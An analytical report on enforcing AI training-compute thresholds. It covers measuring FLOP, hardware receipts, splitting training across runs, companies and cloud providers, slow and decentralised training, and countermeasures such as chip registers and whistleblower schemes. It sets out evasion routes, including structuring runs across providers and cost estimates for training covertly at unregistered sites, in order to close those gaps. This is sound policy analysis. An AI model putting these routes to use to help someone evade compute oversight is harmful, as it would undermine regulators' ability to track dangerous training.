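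Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume a high but achievable level of efficiency, so that a developer can't gain hidden compute by being more efficient than expected. They suggest giving honest operators technical help to reach that level, so that inspectors don't accuse them of hiding compute. Data from similar runs and better models of hardware performance would reduce the uncertainty, but Baker and colleagues expect it to remain significant.

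In the second approach, inspectors estimate the number of operations by multiplying the energy the chips use by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. That ratio varies with factors such as the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the clock speed. In the experiment with two V100s, the median error was 10%. At a facility that performs 10^26 FLOP a year, an error of that size would be 10^25 FLOP, as large as the hidden run.

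Recomputation would make a declared total hard to confirm even if the measurement were exact. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but sensors show that the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the software repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, that would explain about 3.3 × 10^24 of the difference, and the other 1.7 × 10^24 might be work repeated after failures. But the software may have recomputed nothing, and the developer may have used all 5 × 10^24 to train another model. If inspectors accept the whole difference as overhead, they could miss a hidden run half the size of the declared one, but if they accept none of it, they could wrongly accuse a developer that recomputed only to save memory.

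Baker and colleagues suggest a limit on the ratio of operations performed to operations necessary. With a limit of 1.1, a declared run of 10^25 operations could hide at most another 10^24. A limit of 1 would leave no room for hidden operations but would ban recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. Re-executing part of the run could also show how much the declared program recomputes. Inference usually involves no recomputation, so this approach is easier to apply there.

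The third approach compares physical signals from the chips, such as changes in power use over time, with those expected from the verified work. It has much the same weaknesses as using such signals to tell training from inference.

A developer near a threshold benefits from making a run look smaller, but compute accounting also gives a developer hiding a second run a reason to overstate the compute used for its permitted work. It might, for example, declare the same job twice or submit a program containing calculations that the chips never performed. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect the padded programs to be harder to catch. However, nearly complete accounts make transcripts harder to forge, because they leave the developer little compute for forgery.

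Inspectors could install electricity meters today, but the rest of the system isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade methods based on external sensors until much more research is done.

### Counting operations in hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor the data going in and out of the AI chip and count the chip's operations. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key that the processor uses to sign its records.

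During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results, such as activations and updates to the weights. In this design, each result comes with a signed receipt for the compute that went into it. The next chip adds its own operations and passes on a new receipt. An inspector can trace the receipts from the finished model back to its random initial weights and add up the compute they record. To protect the developer's secrets, the chips could combine the receipts into a single signed statement that the model took less than a given number of FLOP.

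If chips passed on only a running total, they would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

They solve this by having each receipt list every contributing chip separately. When a chip receives a list, it compares the entries with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. In the example, both lists end up with 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange.

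The receipts would be misleading if a developer could import the results of earlier training as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of outside data, or make the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait before each restart, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

Even a perfect count would differ from the legal total, because the receipts include all work that could have influenced the result. If the processor counts every operation the chip performs, the receipts would include recomputation, which the EU leaves out. They could also include the training of a parent model. The student model in the earlier example has a legal total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but if its parent had also been trained on chips with receipts, the student's receipts would add up to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But the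 receipts might miss failed attempts at generating synthetic data if a chip never sends the results on, while the Commission counts discarded private samples. To get the legal total, an inspector would need more detailed receipts, which reveal more about how the developer trained the model.

The accuracy of the total also depends on how well each processor counts its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume it can, and mention performance counters, analysis of the program and power measurements as possible methods. Using power measurements would again introduce uncertainty about the number of operations per unit of energy.

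As of April 2025, the full system was still a design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using existing security features to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure than the full design and to need occasional physical inspections.

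Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. Building the system into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimated that such chips would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work.

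## Splitting training over time, models and providers

Even if every training run is measured exactly, a model over the threshold can go unnoticed if nobody adds the runs together. For example, a developer might train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and later do two more runs of the same size, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Each run is 60% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the final model has had 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is 20% above the threshold.

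Whether the law applies depends on its unit of account, the thing whose FLOP it adds up. The smallest unit is a job, a single task that a user submits to a cluster. The largest is the ancestry of a set of weights, meaning all the training anyone ever put into them. The table gives the highest total under each unit, assuming every run consists of ten equal jobs.

| Unit of account | One developer does all three runs | Three companies do one run each |
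|---|---|---|
| Job | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Run | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| One company's work on a model | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Whole ancestry of the weights | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Early American rules didn't clearly cover training split into successive runs. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a rule for fine-tuning, but it seems to have applied only if the starting model was already above 10^26, so it apparently wouldn't have covered three successive runs of 4 × 10^25. SB 53 would count all three because it includes a developer's later modifications.

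### Testing the cumulative rule

The European Commission counts everything a company does to its own model from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, including training after release. The developer above would therefore cross the threshold halfway through its third run. It could not reduce its total of 1.2 × 10^25 by arguing that recital 111 refers only to activities "prior to deployment" and that each release is a new model, because a new model inherits the compute behind its starting weights.

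Compute is harder to count when models are merged, because they can share a base model. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights, the total compute used is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the totals of the two copies would give 1.4 × 10^25, because the base model would count twice. The Commission says to include the compute behind the combined weights, but not how to treat a shared base model. Counting it once is the only reading that matches the compute used.

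A company could train three specialised models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and sell them as one product without ever merging them, using a small program to send each question to the right model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) lists where to draw the boundary of a system with several components as an open question in current definitions. Treating the three as separate models seems right, since none has learned from the others' training. If the company later joined them into one network, the Commission's rule on inherited weights would add up their training compute.

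A cumulative total can be correct and still understate a model's capability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model expansion, which builds a larger model out of a smaller trained one, saves 20–76% of the compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match one that would otherwise need 10^25. Distillation has a similar effect, since the student's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, which would make a student trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP about as good as an ordinary model trained with 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust the count for such savings, but the ranges are so wide that an adjusted total would be much less certain than an unadjusted one.

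### When another company continues the training

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is the company that puts it on the market. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The test works for three equal runs by three companies. The second company adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with the same amount. That is more than a third of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider with a total of 8 × 10^24. The third company adds another 4 × 10^24, half of that total, and becomes the provider of a model with 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. California's law is less clear in this case. It counts the original run and the modifications that "the developer" applies,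 so a literal reader might leave out the second company's work.

The EU rule has a gap for smaller modifications. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 31%, so it doesn't become a provider under the test, and the first company's own version is below the threshold. Neither has to notify, unless the Commission decides that the change was significant anyway. The same could happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

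Repeated modifications widen the gap. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP reaches 1.14 × 10^25 without any of them passing the one-third limit. This assumes that "the original model" means the one each company received. If it means the first model in the chain, the second company already passes the limit, because it adds 1.56 × 10^24 FLOP and the limit is 1.33 × 10^24. The guidelines don't specify which meaning applies, or whether one company has to add up its own successive modifications. Not requiring a company to do so would make little sense, since it could then avoid the rule by doing the same work in two steps.

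The test also changes when the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For the model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit would fall from 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22. The company that added 2.5 × 10^24 would then be a provider, with legal duties it would not have had if the original developer had published the model's training compute.

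Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed a lower limit a few months before the guidelines came out. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate", which explicitly covers repeated modifications. They base the figure on a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, whose error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in that error was about 1%, so they treat a fall of 2% as the smallest reliable improvement. A 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. By the same formula, the Commission's limit of one third corresponds to a fall of about 4%.

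Either limit leaves out most fine-tuning. This is deliberate, because no regulator could follow every modified model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. The Commission expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

But a modification that uses little compute can still improve a model a lot. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cites research in which most of the enhancements studied, including fine-tuning and better prompting, raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Pistillo and Villalobos reply, in effect, that fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities. Both can be true, since a model can get much better at particular tasks without becoming more capable overall. A compute limit will catch someone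 retraining a model under another name, but it is a poor test of whether a modification is dangerous.

### Dividing the work among cloud providers

In money laundering, structuring means splitting a large payment into parts small enough that a bank doesn't have to report them. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. The developer with three runs could do something similar by renting chips from a different cloud provider for each run. This would take little extra work, since it would only have to copy the weights from one provider to the next. Training at several providers at once is technically harder.

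Each provider would have accurate records of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and no record of the rest. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers can probably also tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a large model. Providers would need access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as the type of training data. They would probably also need that access to tell whether a run began from random weights or from a model trained elsewhere.

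Banks deal with a similar problem by verifying who their customers are, and Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers do the same. Their proposal also covers companies that run their own data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rule by being its own provider. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes checks that extend to a customer's ultimate owners and key staff, which would help connect accounts opened through different companies. He considers this straightforward for a single provider, but coordinating providers is harder because a customer turned away by one can divide its work among others or go abroad.

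Providers could also act on their own records before a customer reaches the threshold. Ansari reports that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed warnings when a customer's chip-hours reach set fractions of the threshold. At 40% utilisation, each of the three runs takes about 2.8 million H100-hours, as many as a run of 10^25 FLOP would need at full 16-bit speed. A warning at half that many hours would flag all three. If the work were divided into more parts, the warning would have to come earlier, and it would also flag more ordinary customers.

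If providers pooled their records, they could calculate each customer's total compute, but not the total for each model. Deposits of money can always be added together, but the compute from two training runs should be added only if the weights from one went into the other. A company that trains three unrelated models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would have the same pooled total as the developer above. A regulator could therefore use pooled records to decide whom to question, but not to determine who has crossed the threshold.

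To add up training compute correctly, a regulator needs records that are passed on with the weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests requiring each developer that modifies a model to update the documentation that came with it. A regulator could then trace the history of the weights from the latest version's documentation, provided every company in the chain had been honest. With the hardware receipts that Petrie and Aarne propose, the regulator would not have to trust the companies, and could also count a shared ancestor only once.

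Most of the legal remedies in 2026 rely on the developer's own records. The EU and the three American states count later training, and the one-third test is in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, would have required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. Ansari found in April 2026 that policies in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None of the three had an independent technical way to check whether a developer had split its training to avoid a threshold.

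### Very slow training

At the extreme, a developer could spread its training over years by using only a few chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives 730 days as the time 16 H100s would need to reach its proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. That is about the smallest cluster its draft treaty would monitor.

The institute doesn't state its assumptions, but they can be inferred from the chip's peak speed. At 989 trillion FLOP/s each, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 731 days. The institute therefore assumes 16-bit arithmetic running continuously at full speed for two years. Realistic utilisation would make the run longer, while 8-bit arithmetic, which has about twice the peak speed, would make it shorter.

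| Utilisation | Days with 16-bit arithmetic | Days with 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 731 | 366 |
| 50% | 1,463 | 731 |
| 40% | 1,828 | 914 |
| 30% | 2,438 | 1,219 |

At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the two corrections cancel out, so 730 days is a reasonable figure for a very well-run cluster. An ordinary 16-bit run at 40% utilisation would take five years and cost about $1.3 million at Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 an hour.

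The larger drawback is that the developer's methods go out of date. The institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If a developer fixes its methods at the start, a run of t years is equivalent to t × 3^(−t) years of training with the methods available when it ends. This value is highest for a run of about 11 months. A five-year run would be worth about a sixteenth as much as an 11-month run on the same chips that finished on the same day. Developers can update some methods along the way, so the real loss would be smaller. The institute's treaty would also reduce the loss by restricting research into better algorithms, which would make very slow training more worthwhile than it is now.

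The treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP helps against this, since the 16 chips would reach it in 18 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Inspectors would then have almost five years to find an unapproved run. The institute thinks even a two-year run might be discovered, but doubts that anyone can reliably monitor clusters this small. The count must also never reset, because at this pace the developer performs only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and would never exceed an annual limit of 10^24.

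## Training spread over many small sites

A developer could shorten the five-year run on 16 chips by adding another 16 in a different building, and then more elsewhere. Each site would be too small to require registration under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Until recently this wouldn't have helped much, because chips training one model together had to exchange far more data than an ordinary internet connection can carry. Newer methods require much less exchange, which makes decentralised training (training one model at many separate sites over the internet) a practical way to exceed a threshold.

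### Why large runs have needed one cluster

When many chips train one model, each group of chips usually works on its own copy of the model with a different share of the data. After every step, the groups average the corrections they have calculated for each parameter, so that all the copies stay identical. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one 16-bit number per parameter adds up to 1.15 × 10^12 bits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 gigabits per second or more as the standard connection speed in modern data centres. Sending the bits takes about 3 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, but over three hours at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home speed. If the calculation for each step takes 40 seconds, chips on the home connection would be idle more than 99% of the time.

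DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, avoids most of this waiting. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. Each site then sends only the change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, update their copies and start the next round. If they exchange results every 30 steps instead of every step, they send a thirtieth as much data.

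Later versions reduce the waiting further. Sites can send only the largest changes, in rounded form, and save the rest to add to the next round. They can also exchange one part of the model while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind and Google Research project, introduces another version. According to Rahman, it lets sites with different chips work independently and keeps going if some of them fail.

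The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. Averaging two copies that have improved in different ways can give a worse model than either, so some of the computation is wasted.

### The largest public run

Rahman identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this type. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* how they paid volunteers through a blockchain to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and half of Scher and colleagues' cap. In each round the participants trained for 20 minutes and exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, was 82%.

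Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse on several other tests. The result, which Rahman takes as support for his simulation, is weak evidence for it because the two models learned from different data. Better data could have made up for losses from decentralised training, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully control the comparison.

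A blockchain company, 0G Labs (2026), has a rival claim to the record. It announced in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. The model has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training did not necessarily use more compute. By the 6ND formula, it would have had to process about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B. The company began retraining it publicly in March 2026. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes a June 2026 run by a project called Pluralis that used thousands of chips of different kinds, including gaming hardware, to train a model with only 8 billion parameters.

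INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the same formula, so the record grew eightfold in roughly 15 months. At that rate, a public run would reach 10^25 FLOP around the start of 2028, though two runs are very little evidence for a trend.

Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in the Covenant-72B run to supply about 18 H100-equivalents of chips. The treaty would require registration above 16, so the run doesn't show that anyone can train a large model at sites below the registration level.

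### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used simulations to test whether a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed thresholds with smaller sites, each having no more than 16 H100-equivalents and communicating at 100 megabits per second. He considered only pre-training, because it requires the most communication, and assumed that the authorities were actively looking for the sites.

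He allowed the developer about two years. Very slow training loses value as methods improve, and his calculation also allows for better chips and growing budgets. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates T is about 4.5 months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives 740 days.

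The simulation starts with the operations that the chips perform for training, and reduces this number to allow for several kinds of waste:

- The sites work from increasingly outdated copies between exchanges. This typically costs 2–10%.
- Compressing the differences makes them slightly inaccurate, which costs about 1%.
- Averaging many copies that have learned from different data wastes some of their progress. This is usually the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the compute effective.
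- If the model is too big for one site, several sites each hold a part of it and have to exchange compressed activations, which introduces further errors.

The result is the compute that a single cluster would have needed for equally useful training. Rahman then adjusts separately for model quality. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is ideal. With the same compute, a single cluster could have trained a better model.

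The table gives his cheapest arrangements for exceeding three thresholds, measured in single-cluster terms. Dividing his single-cluster figures by his efficiency factors gives the number of operations performed.

| Threshold | Hardware cost | Sites | Operations performed | Single-cluster equivalent | Adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
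| 10^25 | $31 million | 34 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The costs cover hardware only, not electricity, buildings or staff.

These results are less reliable for the larger cases. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The 10^24 case is fairly believable because it needs only two sites and a model about six times larger than those in the experiments. The 10^25 case has about twice as many copies as the experiments and a model ten times the size. The 10^26 case has thousands of sites, far more than researchers have tested.

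The 10^26 case also needs an implausible amount of data. Rahman assumes the developer never runs out of fresh text, and says the largest cases need tens of trillions of tokens. But his figures for the 10^26 case, 2.5 × 10^26 operations on a model with 180 billion parameters, imply about 235 trillion tokens by the 6ND formula. Repeating data would reduce the need for new text, but the model would learn less from each repetition.

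Other assumptions make decentralised training look harder than it might be. Rahman says his extrapolations are usually pessimistic, and the Covenant-72B run compressed its updates about nine times more than he had originally assumed possible. He also found that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds. The simulation is good evidence that a small registration limit doesn't by itself enforce a cap of 10^24. It is weaker evidence about 10^25, and the $3.8 billion figure for 10^26 is little more than a guess.

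### One run with three totals

In the 10^25 case, the chips perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations. A single cluster could have done equally useful training with 1.0 × 10^25 operations, or produced an equally good model of the ideal size with 6.4 × 10^24. Even with perfect measurement, the same run is 2.7 times the EU threshold, almost exactly at it, or 36% below it, depending on which total the law uses.

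The choice also changes what it costs to exceed 10^25. If the law counts operations performed, 13 of Rahman's 34 sites would be enough, at a hardware cost of about $12 million. If it counts quality-adjusted compute, 101 sites costing $91 million would still fall short at 7.8 × 10^24, while 625 sites costing $441 million would reach 1.2 × 10^25. (He chose these arrangements to minimise the cost of single-cluster compute, so there may be cheaper ways to reach a given quality.)

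The largest total best fits current rules. The European Commission generally counts the compute used for parameter updates, with no discount for inefficiency. Scher and colleagues' treaty defines FLOP as the operations performed in the number format the run used, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

Counting operations performed seems right for a legal threshold. The developer can calculate that total from its records, whereas the other two depend on a simulation. If developers could subtract wasted compute, they would have a reason to exaggerate the waste, and an inspector would have trouble proving them wrong. The quality adjustment would also be inconsistent with how the law treats other developers. They often train a model on more data than is ideal for its size because smaller models are cheaper to run, and the law does not reduce their totals for it. Rahman points out that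 his quality-adjusted total therefore also understates how useful a moderately overtrained model would be.

The disadvantage of counting every operation is that a lawful decentralised project would reach the threshold with a weaker model than a company with one cluster would. In the EU, the project could argue that its model wasn't among the most advanced, but under a cap it would have to stop. The other two totals are still useful to treaty drafters because they better indicate what a violator could build.

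Even counting the operations performed requires a rule for discarded work. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted results in each round, but the software used an average of only 16.9 submissions, partly to filter out poor or dishonest ones. If every participant had done the same amount of honest work, the chips would have performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 44% more than the published total. The Commission counts compute used for discarded synthetic data but not for failed experiments, and it is unclear which of these a discarded submission resembles.

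As with successive runs, the total has to include all the operations used to train the model, across every site, because each site in the 10^25 case performs only about 8 × 10^23 operations.

### The registration rule and its amendment

Scher and colleagues' treaty would require registration and monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", which the original draft defined as a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because connections outside data centres are almost always slower. They chose 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, because very few individuals own that many.

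Since chips that work together count as one cluster, decentralised training was already covered. But an inspector who found one small site would struggle to prove it was part of a larger cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an amendment that addresses this. It also requires a cluster to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the same as 16 H100s.

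Each site normally has to hold the whole model and the extra data needed to train it, so its memory limits the size of the model. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the original limit while training a large model. According to Rahman, the amendment reduces the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer then has to overtrain a smaller model or divide the model between sites, and both waste compute.

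MIRI claimed in April 2026 that the amendment "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. In his paper the following month, Rahman gave the same increase in sites but estimated that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost only about 50% more, with the hardware cost rising from $31 million to about $46 million. The cost rises less than the number of sites, presumably because each site is smaller and cheaper.

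The amendment would not, however, affect Rahman's cheapest way to exceed the treaty's cap of 10^24. That method uses two sites already within the memory limit, so it would still cost $1.6 million. Lowering the limit on computing capacity would help more. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision, which would roughly double the number of sites needed for the same run. But they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smaller limits make monitoring more difficult and intrusive.

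### Finding the sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are his judgement, not the result of tests.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
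| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Slower connections would make decentralised training far more expensive. In the simulation, the hardware needed for 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so a government would have to slow down ordinary households' connections to do this. If it capped only suspicious sites, it would have to find them first.

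Monitoring traffic is less disruptive but unlikely to work. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see how much data a site sends and where, but not what it contains. Rahman calculates that each site in a run above 10^25 would need less than 40 megabits per second, which doesn't stand out from normal use. Barnett thinks internet providers could look for suspicious patterns, but that a competent adversary might evade detection. Cloud companies can detect training somewhat better because they see chip activity as well as traffic, but Ansari reports that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a run is spread across several providers.

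A chip register is another way to address the problem, because decentralised training wastes compute and so needs more chips than a single cluster would. The smaller the run, the more complete the register has to be. With 16 H100-equivalents per site, the three cases in the simulation need at most 32, 544 and about 75,000 H100-equivalents in total. In a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a register that missed 1% would leave 1,000 unregistered, which is enough for either of the first two cases but far too few for the third.

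Location checks would make a register more useful. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message, and the time the chip takes to respond limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors could then detect registered chips that had moved to unexpected places, and investigate if many stopped responding. Most existing chips don't support these checks, and a developer could combine them with newer ones. Rahman also suggests hardware that allows high-speed communication only within an approved group of chips. He expects this to block decentralised training directly, but that seems doubtful because DiLoCo was designed to work without high-speed communication.

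Whistleblower programmes can start immediately and work better the more people are involved. The American programme for securities fraud pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and Rahman proposes a similar one for unauthorised training. Suppose each site has one person who understands its purpose, and that person has a 2% chance per year of reporting it. Over two years, the chance of at least one report is about 8% with two sites, 75% with 34, and over 99% with 170. With these invented numbers, the fivefold increase in sites under the memory amendment matters more than the 50% increase in cost.

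MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, so its operator could never rule out a technician reporting it. Rahman's simulation doesn't support that number for the lower thresholds. A two-site operation might need only a handful of trusted people, and another country may be unable to reward or protect potential informants inside a state programme.

Inspections work best when something else has raised suspicion. Under their last arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces a limited number of times, and Rahman gives 18 inspections a year as the precedent. At that rate, random visits would have little chance of finding 34 small sites among all the places that house computers. But records found at one site can lead inspectors to the rest. Inspectors should then visit the suspected sites at the same time, because training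 that uses newer methods can continue after losing some sites.

Financial investigators can also look for split chip orders, much as banks look for structured deposits, so they are likely to notice a private group spending $441 million on AI chips even if it divides the purchases. They are much less likely to notice one spending $1.6 million. The countermeasures therefore work well together against large networks but leave a gap for small ones near the treaty's cap.

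### Whether anyone can govern distributed computing

Some advocates of decentralised AI think control over data centres will soon matter much less. An opinion piece in Fair Observer argues that a network of independent contributors may prove harder to beat than any nation-state, and compares big data centres to the mainframes that personal computers replaced. If they are right, regulators couldn't rely on a few large facilities and companies, and a threshold would bind only developers who chose to obey it.

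The record so far doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly 140 times the total for Covenant-72B. Returns also fall quickly as a network grows. In the simulation, the 10^26 case costs over 120 times as much as the 10^25 case but provides only about three times the quality-adjusted compute.

Open networks are also easy to detect. A project that recruits strangers has to advertise, and Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants from public blockchain records. Their participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. A government that wanted to stop such a run would know about it and have a company to approach. A developer that owns all its sites can avoid this publicity, but then it has to buy the chips and employ the people itself, which registers and whistleblower programmes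 are meant to detect.

The sceptics' case gets stronger if AI methods keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and concludes that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Problems would start well before then. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two years. On Rahman's figures, the hardware to train it at unregistered sites would then cost $1.6 million instead of $31 million.

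## What monitoring a halt has to detect

Halts on AI development differ in what people may still do with their chips. The strictest kind requires owners to switch the chips off. A milder kind allows inference on existing models but no training, and the mildest also allows training runs below a set size. Inspectors have to find out more when a halt permits more.

| What stays legal | What an inspector has to establish | What counts as a breach |
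|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The chips draw no power | Any use of the chips |
| Inference | No chip is training a model | Training of any size |
| Inference and small training runs | No training run exceeds the limit | A run above the limit |

Suppose a halt applies to the 3,350 H100s that the developer in the worked example used for pre-training. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so these chips would draw about 3.4 megawatts in use. An inspector can distinguish that from zero with an ordinary electricity meter, without learning anything about the developer's software.

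The rule has to require that the chips are off, not just idle. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle A100 drawing between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Across 3,350 A100s, that 33-watt difference would add up to about 110 kilowatts, enough to run a few hundred of them at full power. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP within a year.

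Owners can also switch their chips back on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with intact chips could leave an agreement and resume training quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain.

If inference stays legal, the power meter will show several megawatts whether or not the developer is complying, so the inspector has to distinguish training from legal work on the same chips. Even a short fine-tuning run is a breach. Allowing inference also assumes that existing models are safe to keep using. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive monitoring.

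If small training runs are legal, detecting training doesn't prove a breach. At 40% utilisation, the developer's 3,350 chips would reach Scher and colleagues' approval level of 10^22 FLOP in about two hours and their cap of 10^24 in about nine days. The inspector therefore needs to know how long the run has lasted, how many chips it uses, and whether it started from already trained weights. For runs that need approval, the inspector would also check that the developer uses only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research.

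### Monitoring in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would first have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find the chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data and tips from informants. Owners would then have to keep their chips in monitored facilities, except for groups of chips too small to need registration.

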